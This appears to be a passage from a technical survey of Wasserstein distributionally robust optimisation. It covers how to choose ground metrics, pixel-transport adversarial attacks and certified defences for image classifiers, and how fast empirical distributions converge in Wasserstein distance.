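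Star ratings have a clear order, but the gaps between them are a matter of judgement. If gₖ is the distance between k and k + 1 stars, the area formula for ordered outcomes becomes

$$W_1(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\,\lvert F_p(k)-F_q(k)\rvert.$$

Equal gaps between adjacent ratings are the usual choice. If customers often hesitate between four and five stars but rarely between one and two, a larger g₁ (the gap between one and two stars) matches their behaviour better.

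For doses, the analyst has to choose a scale. Going from 5 to 10 mg doubles a dose, while going from 100 to 105 mg raises it by 5%. Both changes are a distance of 5 in milligrams, but in base-2 logarithms the distances are 1 and 0.07. Milligrams suit errors of a fixed size, such as misreading a syringe by one mark, and logarithms suit errors in proportion to the dose. A misplaced decimal point, which is a mistake people do make, is not a small change on either scale.

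### Hours of the day and places joined by roads

On a number line, 23:00 and 01:00 are 22 hours apart. A circular metric uses the shorter distance around the clock, min(|a − b|, 24 − |a − b|), which is 2 hours.

The area formula needs one change for a circle. On a line, the net probability that moves forwards across time x is F_q(x) − F_p(x). On a circle, a plan can also carry an amount c forwards across midnight, and this amount adds to the flow at every other time of day. The cheapest plan picks the best c:

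$$W_1(p,q)=\min_{c}\int_0^{24}\lvert F_q(x)-F_p(x)+c\rvert\,dx.$$

Suppose a tenth of a city's emergency calls move from 23:00 to 01:00. With c = 0, the transport plan moves them 22 hours back through the day, and the integral is 2.2. With c = 0.1, the plan moves them 2 hours forward across midnight, and the integral is 0.2.

The model has to treat the hour as circular too. Suppose a linear model takes the hour as a number from 0 to 24, with weight w. Its score changes by almost 24w between 23:59 and 00:00, a rate of about 1,439w per hour on the circle, so its loss does not change gradually across midnight. Replacing the hour with the sine and cosine of its angle on the clock face removes the jump.

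Distances between places cause a similar problem. Suppose two houses face each other across a river, 1 km apart in a straight line and 9 km apart by road, and an ambulance station stands next to one of them. If the loss is the distance an ambulance drives, it differs by 9 km between the houses, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 9 when the ground metric is straight-line distance. With road distance, the constant is at most 1, because the drives to any two places differ by at most the road distance between them.

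On a road network without loops, W1 can be computed without a linear program. Removing any one road would split the network in two, so every plan must move the difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to either side along that road. W1 is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the length of its road. If the network has loops, there can be several routes between two points, and finding the flow that minimises total probability times distance is again a linear program.

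The ground metric should reflect whatever causes the shift. Road distance is right for calls that follow people and vehicles, but not for calls about smoke from a fire, which crosses the river directly.

### Raw pixels and text

Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of plausibility. If a 32 × 32 grey image consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the camera sideways by one pixel gives an image that looks the same, but every pixel switches between 0 and 1. The l2 distance between the two images is 32, the largest possible. Loss does not change gradually with pixel distance either, since l∞ changes of 8/255 can make even a robustly trained network misclassify many more images. Pixel norms describe sensor noise reasonably well, but a distance on the pixel grid deals better with small movements.

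Text has both problems too. Changing "the scan shows no tumour" to "the scan shows a tumour" replaces one word and reverses the meaning, while a harmless paraphrase can replace nearly every word. A metric that counts edits therefore places the reversal close to the original and such a paraphrase far from it. To avoid this, many systems turn sentences into vectors with a neural network and measure the distance between the vectors. Paraphrases are then usually closer, but the network's mistakes carry over into the metric, and the adversary may move to vectors that do not match any sentence.

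### Units and standardising

A metric that combines several features depends on their units. Suppose a data set records height in centimetres and weight in kilograms, and the ground metric is the l2 norm. A radius of 1 lets the adversary change everyone's height by 1 cm or everyone's weight by 1 kg. If the analyst records height in metres instead, the same radius lets the adversary change everyone's height by 1 m.

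Standardising divides each feature by its standard deviation sⱼ, so the distance becomes

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_j\bigl((x_j-x'_j)/s_j\bigr)^2}.$$

Changing a feature's units changes sⱼ by the same factor, so this distance stays the same. With standard deviations of 10 cm and 15 kg, a radius of 0.1 allows everyone's measurements to shift by 1 cm or by 1.5 kg. Using the inverse of the full covariance matrix makes the ball independent of any invertible linear change of variables, not only changes of units. With either method, the analyst must still choose between a dose and its logarithm.

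Standardising also assumes that features shift in proportion to their spread. Adult heights vary by many centimetres, but a hospital is unlikely to measure all of its patients 5 cm too tall. Outliers inflate a feature's standard deviation and make distances along it too small, which is a reason to scale by the interquartile range instead.

Another option is to set a separate limit for each feature. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe a robust regression by Xu and colleagues in which the changes to feature j, taken over all examples, have an l2 norm of at most cⱼ. The result is ordinary regression with the penalty Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|, where βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j. If the unit of height changes from centimetres to metres, cⱼ falls by a factor of 100 and βⱼ rises by the same factor, so the penalty stays the same. The analyst doesn't have to decide how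 many kilograms are equivalent to a centimetre, but must choose a limit for every feature.

### The cost of changing a label

For labelled data, the ground metric must also assign a distance between different labels. Many methods make this distance infinite. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do so in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* because it often gives simpler formulas and expresses trust in the process that produces the label for a given input.

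If the ground metric puts different labels at infinite distance, no probability can move from one label to another, so every distribution in the ball has the same label frequencies as the training data. If a disease becomes twice as common, the new distribution is outside the ball at any finite radius. The adversary can also move an input so far that its true label would change, but the input still keeps its old label.

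If changing a label adds a finite distance κ, at most a share ε/κ of the labels can change. With a radius ε of 0.1 and κ = 5, this limit is 2%, which might suit a data set in which annotators get about one label in fifty wrong. But changing that many labels uses up the whole radius, so the inputs cannot change at all. Chen and Paschalidis describe a classifier by Bertsimas and colleagues that avoids this trade-off by limiting the number of wrong labels separately from the changes to the inputs.

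For ordered labels, the ground metric can depend on how far apart the labels are. Doctors grade diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe form), and are more likely to confuse neighbouring grades than opposite ends of the scale. If the distance between grades y and y′ is |y − y′|, a radius of 0.1 lets 10% of the labels move by one grade, or 2.5% move from 0 to 4. If the distance between any two different grades were 1, 10% could move from 0 to 4. Unordered labels may also have useful distances, such as the number of steps up the family tree from two animal species to a common ancestor.

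### Metrics from observed movements

Where some movements are on record, they can show which directions should be cheap. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, call their method ReshapeOT. It starts from pairs of points before and after a shift. If Δ is the displacement of a pair and Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ over all pairs, the new distance is

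$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}(I+\eta\Sigma)^{-1}(x-y)}.$$

This is a Mahalanobis metric, which uses a matrix to weight directions differently. The constant η sets the strength of the effect. If all the observed displacements lie along one line, the setting used in the tests below makes distances along that line about ten times smaller and leaves distances at right angles to it unchanged.

The tests used hourly records of air quality in an Italian city and of energy use in a house. The source was the data at one hour of the day and the target was the data from the same days one to six hours later, so the researchers knew every point's true destination. ReshapeOT was given five of the true pairs. The table gives the average distance between a point's true destination and the one assigned by the optimal transport plan under squared distance.

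| Data and shift | Euclidean metric | ReshapeOT, five true pairs | ReshapeOT, same points paired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, 1 hour | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Air quality, 6 hours | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Energy use, 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Energy use, 6 hours | 1.82 | 1.26 | 1.98 |

The gain comes mostly from knowing which point went where, since random pairing removes most or all of it. More pairs help. In a version of the method that measures distances after a non-linear transformation, 20 pairs cut the six-hour error for energy use to 0.63. The researchers searched for the settings that gave the lowest errors on these data sets, so errors on new data may be higher.

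A single matrix shortens distances along the same directions everywhere, which does not suit a rotation. When two crescent-shaped clouds of points were rotated by 90 degrees, the error was 1.33 with the Euclidean metric, and the matrix version with 40 known pairs only lowered it to 1.06. The non-linear version lowered it to 0.10.

Bird migration is a direct test of whether distance reflects how plausible a movement is. The Euclidean metric treats a 500 km flight the same in every direction, although birds in North America mostly fly south in autumn. Naumann and colleagues matched 2,266 bird positions to positions a week later without using the birds' identities. The Euclidean plan moved many birds east or west. After they added 47 weekly movements from four tracked birds, the plan mostly ran from north to south. They picked the four birds by hand and judged the result from maps, and they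 warn that unrepresentative movements can lead to wrong results.

Naumann and colleagues use the metric to work out how data moved, not to train robust models. In a robust problem, the metric would enlarge the ball for the same radius, because its distances are never longer than Euclidean ones. The analyst would have to reduce the radius to keep unlikely directions out.

An older approach measures distance along the data themselves. It joins each data point to its nearest neighbours and takes the shortest path through the resulting network. In work posted in 2022, Huguet and colleagues computed Wasserstein distances with ground metrics of this kind. These metrics lengthen distances across empty regions, whereas ReshapeOT shortens distances along known routes. Shortest-path metrics provide little information about a shift that moves data into a region where the network has no points, such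 as a shift caused by a new scanner's artefacts.

### Costs from prior knowledge

A model from a larger, related population can also shape the metric. Suppose it predicts the outcome for input x as θᵀx. For linear regression with fixed outputs, the 2025 method by Wang and colleagues sets the squared cost of a move Δ to

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,(\theta^{\top}\Delta)^2.$$

The metric assigns a larger distance to moves that change the old model's prediction, and an infinite λ rules them out. For example, let θ = (1, 0) and let the new model have the weights (3, −4) from the earlier comparison of penalties. Setting λ = 3 lowers the penalty factor from 5 to 4.27, as the matrix diag(4, 1) did in that comparison. With an infinite λ it falls to 4, because the adversary can no longer change the first feature.

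At a large radius, an ordinary Wasserstein ball pushes all the weights to zero. With an infinite λ, it instead pushes them towards a multiple of θ, so the learner keeps the old model's pattern of weights. The multiple is estimated from the data and can be negative if θ points in the wrong direction.

In simulated classification tasks with 20 training examples and 150 features, this method was up to 2% more accurate than another knowledge-transfer method. With 50 or 80 examples the two performed about equally, and both clearly beat a Wasserstein method that ignored the old model. If λ is infinite, however, the protection does not cover a new scanner that changes θᵀx, because the ball excludes that shift at every radius.

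*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Si and Liu, 2026) extends the cost to several directions, each with its own λ. The directions can come from models of other populations or from the main patterns in a large unlabelled sample. Cross-validation chooses the values of λ, so a direction that does not help prediction can get little or no weight.

They also use a weaker requirement than usual to choose the radius. The ball only has to contain some distribution for which the true best parameters are optimal, and this need not be the source distribution. For a fixed number of features, a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough, where n is the sample size.

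### Costs trained for the decision

Some methods choose the metric for its effect on the final decision. In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) look for the metric that gives the lowest worst-case loss among those whose ball probably contains the source distribution. Their algorithm solves the robust problem, computes how the worst-case loss depends on the metric, adjusts the metric to lower that loss, and repeats.

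On its own, this procedure would assign such large distances to all harmful moves that the ball would offer no protection. To prevent this, the algorithm resamples the data with replacement and penalises metrics that leave too many of the resamples outside the ball. In one example with 30 observations, it drew 20 resamples and aimed to keep at least 90% of them inside.

In an investment problem with two assets, the trained metric assigned large distances to moves towards low returns. Across 500 simulated data sets with three assets, both the worst-case loss and the loss under the true distribution fell on average, most of all for small samples. Without the penalty, the ball could shrink so far that it excluded the true distribution. Improvements were similar in a regression test where the metric also assigned finite distances to changes in the outputs, so that the adversary could move them.

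With this approach, distance no longer reflects plausibility. The metric assigns larger distances to harmful directions because they are harmful, whether or not they are likely. Resampling checks that the ball still covers sampling error, but it cannot show how the target will differ from the source. If returns fall after training, the trained ball may offer less protection than a Euclidean one.

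Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, train a metric for controlling a system under random disturbances and prove that it keeps a statistical guarantee. Their distance is ‖Λ(z − z′)‖₂ for a matrix Λ. If s is the largest factor by which Λ stretches any vector, the new Wasserstein distance is at most s times the Euclidean one. Multiplying the radius by s therefore makes the new ball contain the whole Euclidean ball, and so the source distribution whenever the Euclidean ball contains it. This holds for every Λ at once, including one learned from the same data.

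The drawback is a larger ball. With Λ = diag(2, 1) and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the new radius is 0.2. The adversary can still move all the data by 0.1 in the first direction, but can now move them by 0.2 in the second. For any fixed controller, the worst-case loss over this ball is at least as high as over the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1. A better result therefore requires a different controller or a comparison with a larger Euclidean ball.

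### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with many features by a few directions. It chooses the directions that leave the smallest squared error E when someone reconstructs the data from the summary. Because the loss is squared, a robust version needs order 2. Xu, Wood and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry*, show that with a Euclidean metric the worst-case error is

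$$\bigl(\sqrt{E}+\varepsilon\bigr)^2.$$

The adversary can increase the error by one unit per unit of distance, whichever directions the summary keeps. The worst-case error therefore gives the same ranking of summaries as E, so robust PCA gives the same result as ordinary PCA at every radius.

Weighting the ground metric can change which direction the summary keeps. Xu and colleagues minimise √E + εa, where E is the mean squared reconstruction error, ε is the radius of the neighbourhood, and a is the largest reconstruction error that a move of length 1 can create. The square of this sum is an upper bound on the worst-case error. Suppose two independent features have variances of 1.21 and 1, and the summary can keep only one direction. Ordinary PCA keeps the first feature, which leaves √E = 1. Now suppose the metric counts a change in the first feature as twice as long as an equal change in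 the second. The sum is then 1 + ε if the method keeps the first feature and 1.1 + ε/2 if it keeps the second. Above a radius of 0.2, the method keeps the second feature, because a move of a given length can change it by twice as much as the first.

The researchers tried two ways of setting the ground metric from the training data. The residual metric assigns small distances to changes in a feature if ordinary PCA leaves much of that feature's variation unexplained. The component metric does so if the feature contributes strongly to the directions that PCA keeps. In simulations with 20 features and 100 training examples, the target had extra variation in three of the features. The table gives the reduction in reconstruction error on the target compared with ordinary PCA. "Overlap" measures how much the strongest directions in the training data already pointed towards those three features.

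| Setting | Residual metric | Component metric |
|---|---|---|
| Strong shift, no overlap | 9.56% | 2.87% |
| Strong shift, overlap of 0.30 | −0.74% | 11.78% |
| No shift, no overlap | −2.72% | −0.83% |
| No shift, overlap of 0.30 | 0.05% | −2.67% |

Choosing the wrong metric loses most of the benefit or makes the results slightly worse. A suitable metric can help even without a shift. In a different simulation with 200 examples, the component metric lowered the average error from 32.11 to 31.24, where the best possible error was 31.00.

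On real data, Xu and colleagues fitted the residual version to standardised measurements of image regions showing foliage and tested it on regions showing paths. With 200 training examples, the error was 30% lower than with ordinary PCA. When they fitted it to windows and tested it on brick walls, the error was 19% lower. They chose these two of the 42 possible pairs because they expected ordinary PCA to miss important directions, so the results do not show how often the method helps.

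### Learning the metric from the data it guards

If the metric is learned from the source data, the ball can exclude shifts that those data lack. Suppose a scanner setting barely varied during training, with a standard deviation of 0.01. After standardising, a change of 1 unit becomes a distance of 100, which practically excludes it from a ball of modest radius. Yet a hospital with another scanner may use a different setting for every patient. Xu and colleagues add a small constant to each variance, which keeps the distance finite but does not reflect how likely the change is.

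Their radius, which they set in the same way as Wang, Si and Liu, remains valid in large samples if the learned metric converges to a fixed limit that gives every direction a positive, finite length. Wang, Si and Liu build their directions without using the target sample. Their confidence regions remain asymptotically valid when cross-validation chooses the settings from a fixed, finite list, provided one setting is clearly best as the sample grows. Ohnemus and colleagues have no proof that their resampling check keeps the true distribution in the ball.

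All these guarantees concern sampling error. The calibrated radius shrinks as data accumulate, so the robust PCA of Xu and colleagues approaches ordinary PCA on the source, even if the target still differs from it. Wang and colleagues (2026) do prove that their regions cover the best parameters of future populations more often than standard regions do, assuming that those parameters vary mainly outside the directions that the metric protects.

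An analyst can test that kind of assumption with data from an earlier shift. For example, the analyst can use records from a third hospital, kept out of training, to check whether the metric assigns a small or large distance to a real change of scanner. Resampling the source cannot test this, because it only repeats readings the source already contains.

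## Images as mass on a grid: attacks that move pixels

Pixel norms exaggerate small shifts of an image, as the shifted stripes showed. To avoid this, several papers since 2019 have applied the earth mover's distance to the brightness in single images instead of to data sets, and used it to limit how far an attacker can move brightness across the pixel grid.

The outcomes are now pixel positions, and the probability at each position is its share of the image's total brightness. The ground metric is the distance between positions, in pixels. With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can move 10% of the brightness by one pixel or 5% by two pixels. A colour image has three grids, one for each colour, and brightness cannot move between them.

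Attacks in a Wasserstein ball around a data set, such as the one by Le and colleagues, move whole images and share one budget among them. An attack that moves pixel mass has a separate limit for each image, so it perturbs each example individually, with W1 in place of an l_p norm. Like an l_p attack, it corresponds to a W∞ ball around the data set, but the ground metric between images is itself an earth mover's distance.

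### A stroke on a small grid

Take a black image of 5 × 5 pixels with a white vertical stroke in the first column. Black is 0 and white is 1.

| Change | l∞ | l2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke moves one pixel right | 1 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Stroke moves three pixels right | 1 | 3.16 | 3 |
| A tenth of its brightness moves one pixel right | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Whole image becomes 10% darker | 0.1 | 0.22 | no plan exists |

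Moving the stroke by one pixel changes ten pixels by the full range, so the l∞ distance is the largest possible, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Moving it by three pixels gives the same l∞ and l2 distances, because both norms compare only pixels at the same position. But W1 grows with the distance the stroke moves. The dual form confirms the values in the table, because the column number is a 1-Lipschitz function whose average rises by one for each pixel the stroke moves.

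Darkening every pixel by a tenth of its value is a small change in the l∞ norm, but it removes a tenth of the total brightness, and a transport plan always preserves the total. If we rescale both images to the same total, they become identical and W1 is zero.

Shifting a whole image by one pixel takes a radius of 1, which is small only compared with the radius for longer shifts. Many of the attacks below use a radius of 0.1 or much less. At those radii an attacker can move part of the brightness by a pixel or two but cannot shift the whole image.

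### The first attack

Eric Wong, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter introduced this threat model, or set of permitted changes, in 2019. Their attack is a form of projected gradient descent. After each step, it finds the image closest to the current one within the permitted W1 distance of the original. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a transport plan has over a million entries, and the attack must compute a new one at every step.

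To save time, they solved an approximate problem that rewards plans for spreading brightness over many destinations. The best plan then has the form

$$\pi(i,j)=a_i\,e^{-\psi d(i,j)}\,b_j,$$

where ψ acts as a price per unit of distance. Sinkhorn iteration, a standard method for such problems, adjusts the numbers a so that the shipments out of each pixel match the original image, then adjusts the numbers b to fit the new image, and repeats. The modified version also adjusts ψ to meet the budget. To shrink the plan further, each pixel can send brightness only within a 5 × 5 window, which leaves 25 entries per pixel.

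At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 3%. Adversarial training against it raised accuracy under attack to 76%. Two papers in 2020 showed that this defence was much weaker than it looked.

### Dimming and clipping

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a flaw in the definition. It compared only each pixel's share of the total brightness, so a uniformly dimmed image was at distance zero from the original. When they divided every pixel value in the MNIST test set by 30, the defended network misclassified 86% of the images. Their repaired definition requires the attacked image to have the same total brightness as the original and every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1.

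The search for attacks could also produce pixels brighter than white, which it then clipped to 1. Clipping removes brightness and can push an image outside the ball. The 2019 attack often used less than half its budget, so this rarely mattered. With stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues therefore built the upper limit on each pixel into the Sinkhorn iteration.

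They also made the attack stronger by taking larger steps and by using the size of each pixel's gradient as well as its sign. At a radius of about 0.1, the defended CIFAR-10 network was 82% accurate under the 2019 attack. Larger steps lowered this to 55%, and both changes together to 20%.

A network retrained against the new attack kept 52% accuracy at this radius. Its accuracy fell to 43% at twice the radius, then stayed there while the radius grew another eightfold. An increase that large should reduce accuracy further, which suggests that the attack was not making full use of the larger radius and that the true robust accuracy is lower.

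### Exact projections

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) traced much of the original attack's weakness to its approximate projection. Wu, Wang and Yu took two random distributions 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would end at a distance of 0.5, but the Sinkhorn projection ended between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the strength of its entropy regularisation. It moved the distribution inwards even when the ball had a radius of 1 and already contained it. In an attack, this projection repeatedly pulls the image back towards the original.

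Their own method searches over transport plans directly and computes the attacked image from the plan. With a fixed penalty per unit of distance, the projection can be solved separately for each pixel, just as the worst-case loss can be solved separately for each example. Bisection finds the right penalty in about 15 steps. A final correction brings all pixels back into the permitted range without losing brightness.

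This attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 95% to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the radius at which the 2019 attack did similar damage. At 0.005, the Sinkhorn attack left accuracy at 85.7% with its original settings and 65.6% with the best settings that ran without numerical errors.

Wu and colleagues also produced the first attacks of this kind on ImageNet, where a full transport plan has billions of entries. Using the 5 × 5 window, they reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72% to 7% at a radius of 0.005. They tested only 100 images, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

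The table gives the accuracy of the defended networks from 2019 and of networks retrained against the stronger attacks.

| Test | 2019 defence, 2019 attack | 2019 defence, 2020 attack | Retrained, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius about 0.1 (Hu and colleagues) | 82% | 20% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 (Wu and colleagues) | 81.5% | 41.2% | 56.8% |
| MNIST, radius 0.5 (Wu and colleagues) | 86.5% | 0.6% | 59.7% |

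The CIFAR-10 radii are not directly comparable, because the first paper adds up the distances in the three colour channels and the second measures movement as a share of the whole image's brightness. The MNIST radii are easier to compare because the images have one channel. On MNIST, the attack by Hu and colleagues reduced the 2019 defended network's accuracy to 39% at a radius of about 0.13, while the exact attack reduced it to 1.1% at the smaller radius of 0.1.

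An undefended MNIST network kept 63.4% accuracy under the exact attack at that radius. Adversarial training therefore made the network more vulnerable, probably because it learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

### Noise in the flows between pixels

A certified defence avoids this cycle of attacks and repairs because it comes with a proof that no attack within a given radius can change the prediction. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the first certified defence for this threat model. It builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The attacker's change can shift the vote only slightly if the noise is large by comparison.

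Existing methods of this type could already certify robustness to changes with a bounded l1 norm. Levine and Feizi extended them to W1 by describing a change to an image as flows across the borders between neighbouring pixels. If a tenth of the brightness in a row moves two pixels to the right, the flow is 0.1 across each of two borders. The flows add up to 0.2, which is the W1 distance between the original and changed images.

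On a two-dimensional grid, different flows can produce the same change, for example when one of them also sends some brightness around in a loop. The smallest total flow that produces the change equals W1 when the ground metric counts steps along rows and columns. Straight-line distances are shorter by a factor of at most √2, so the certified radius divided by √2 is valid for them too.

The defence adds random noise to the flow across every border, so whatever one pixel gains its neighbour loses. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, the certified radius for straight-line distances is

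$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With σ = 0.01 and s = 99%, this gives a radius of 0.0115. The method estimates s from 10,000 noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Adding independent noise to each pixel also gives a certificate, but a weaker one. Suppose the classifier relies on the total brightness of a 10 × 10 patch. Independent noise on its 100 pixels gives that total a variance of 100σ². With noise in the flows, the flows between pixels inside the patch cancel, and only those across the 40 pixel borders around its edge change the total. The variance is then 40σ², so the classifier can tolerate a larger σ. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with noise in the flows and 0.0062 with noise on the pixels.

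These radii are small. The MNIST result covers moving 1.3% of the brightness by one pixel, and on CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.000223. The smoothed MNIST network typically withstood attacks with the 2019 method up to a radius about a hundred times larger than the certified one. Some of that gap is probably due to the weakness of the attack. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the threat model and the defence to time series, and reported that smoothing had limited success in both certified and measured accuracy.

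### Use in recent work

The threat model still appears to be a minority choice. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, describe norm limits as the usual way to test robustness and list transport costs, learned perceptual distances and spatial transformations among the alternatives. Their study keeps an $\ell_1$ limit and adds a cap on the change to each pixel value. The cap limits how concentrated a change can be, but neither the cap nor the norm depends on where the pixels are.

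*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also calls pixel norms widespread, but says their relation to human perception "is not straightforward". Work on certified defences favours pixel norms too. For example, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) judges the leading methods by their performance against l2 changes.

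Even broad sets of attacks can leave out pixel transport. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) train against 21 types of attack, including blur, fog and elastic distortion, but none with a Wasserstein limit. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses the earth mover's distance between individual images, but to find images as far from the original as possible. Recent transport-based training, such as that of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, moves whole images.

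### Shifts, rotations and blur

A main reason for measuring transport on the grid was to cover everyday changes such as small shifts and rotations. Hu and colleagues tested whether their retrained networks handled such changes better than ordinary networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Change | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, retrained | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
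| None | 94.8 | 84.4 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 93.6 | 81.7 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Rotation by 20° | 64.1 | 70.6 | 91.9 | 79.1 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 35.1 | 69.5 | 98.6 | 88.0 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining clearly helped against blur and helped somewhat against the largest rotation. In other cases it mostly lowered accuracy, often by about as much as on unaltered images.

The W1 distance does not explain the pattern. On CIFAR-10, a 5° rotation and the 3-pixel blur both moved images an average of 0.8 from the original, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 82.8% on the rotated images and nearly doubled on the blurred ones. The ordinary network was already accurate on slightly rotated images, so accuracy there had little room to improve.

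Hu and colleagues suggest that defences need to withstand attacks within larger Wasserstein balls. They also note that these balls contain many irregular rearrangements, whereas shifts, rotations and blur move neighbouring pixels in a smooth pattern. Restricting the balls to smooth movements might help, but the most direct way, limiting how much the movement varies across the image, makes the optimization problem non-convex.

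Other kinds of attack show similar conflicts. Wang and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network that resisted l∞ attacks and fine-tuned it briefly against one type of attack at a time. Training against l_p attacks improved robustness to most of the distortions, but training against a distortion usually lowered robustness to l_p attacks. Robustness under one measure of distance is therefore weak evidence of robustness under another.

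### When a small move changes the meaning

Levine and Feizi justify the threat model intuitively by arguing that moving a given amount of brightness a short way is less noticeable than moving it a long way. But W1 averages over the whole image, so an attacker can change a small detail completely while keeping W1 small. Suppose a scanned price of "1.50" is made up of 100 white pixels on black, one of which is the decimal point. Moving that pixel three positions, to the edge of the nearest digit, gives a W1 of 0.03 and turns the price into 150. Shifting the entire price by one pixel gives a W1 of 1, yet anyone would still read it as 1.50.

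The attacks themselves can be concentrated in this way. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter noticed that their perturbations followed the outlines of objects. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward for spreading, so the pattern need not mean that the distance respects an image's structure. This reward makes each pixel share its brightness almost evenly with its neighbours, so the exchanges cancel in flat regions and leave a visible change only at edges. With an exact projection, the outlines disappear and the attack moves the brightness of only a few pixels.

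## How much data a Wasserstein guarantee needs

In a pixel attack, the radius limits how much an attacker can change one image. A ball around a data set may only need to cover sampling error, the difference between the empirical distribution of the training examples and the distribution they were drawn from. This is enough if future data come from the same source, and the radius can then shrink as the sample grows. How fast it can shrink depends on what the ball has to contain.

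### The distance from a sample to its source

Suppose the source distribution is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube, and a learner draws n independent examples. Any transport plan from the source to the sample must move all the probability to these n examples, so W1 is at least the average distance from a random point in the cube to the nearest example.

Balls of radius r around the examples have a total volume of at most n·v·rᵈ, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. At least 1 − n·v·rᵈ of the cube therefore lies farther than r from every example. Adding this up over all r until it reaches zero gives

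$$W_1\ \ge\ \frac{d}{d+1}\,(n v)^{-1/d}.$$

The bound holds however well the examples are placed. With the l2 norm in ten dimensions, the bound is 0.415 for 1,000 examples and 0.208 for a million, so a thousand times as much data only halves it.

Fournier and Guillin (2013) prove in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* that, in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the expected W1 distance between the empirical distribution of n samples and the true distribution is at most a constant times n^(−1/d). The rate is n^(−1/2) in one dimension, and their bound has an extra logarithmic factor in two. This dependence on d is known as the curse of dimensionality.

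| Dimension | Rate | Data needed to halve W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| 10 | $n^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times |
| 30 | $n^{-1/30}$ | about 1.07 billion times |

These rates assume that extreme values are rare enough. Suppose about 1/n of the probability lies beyond n^(1/q), for some q above 1. A sample of size n may well miss that region, and moving its probability back to the sampled points adds about n^(1/q)/n to W1. With q = 1.5 this term is n^(−1/3), so halving W1 takes 8 times as much data even in one dimension.

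When data fall in separate clusters, the W1 distance between the sample and the population shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2). In the clinic with two equal groups of patients, whose measurements are 0 and 100, a sample of 100 patients has on average about 4 too many in one group, which puts W1 at about 4. The same imbalance puts W2 at about 20, and W2 falls only as n^(−1/4). W∞ stays at 100 unless the sample splits exactly evenly between the groups.

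### How the ground metric changes the rate

A data set may have many features but few degrees of freedom. If each sample consists of 50 temperature readings that all depend smoothly on one heater setting, the data lie on a curve, and the W1 distance between the empirical and true distributions falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of samples.

Dedecker, Fischer and Michel (2026), in *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance*, express this through covering numbers. Let Δ be the diameter of the set that contains the data, meaning the largest ground distance between two of its points. The set has covering dimension k if, for some constant b, it takes at most b(Δ/δ)ᵏ balls of radius δ to cover it. For k above 2, the expected W1 distance is then at most a constant times

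$$\Delta\, n^{-1/k}.$$

Boissard and Le Gouic had earlier established this bound on the average distance. Dedecker and colleagues also bound the probability of an unusually large distance, using the distribution's dimension k in place of the number of features. Weed and Bach had shown in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) that the rate for a k-dimensional distribution is exactly n^(−1/k).

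The ground metric affects both Δ and k. Multiplying all distances by ten multiplies Δ and the radius needed by ten. Stretching a single feature can also raise Δ, but it leaves k unchanged. Other changes raise k. For example, replacing every distance with its square root gives a new metric and doubles the covering dimension k, because a ball of radius δ in the new metric is a ball of radius δ² in the old one. For data that fill ten dimensions, halving W1 would then take about a million times as much data.

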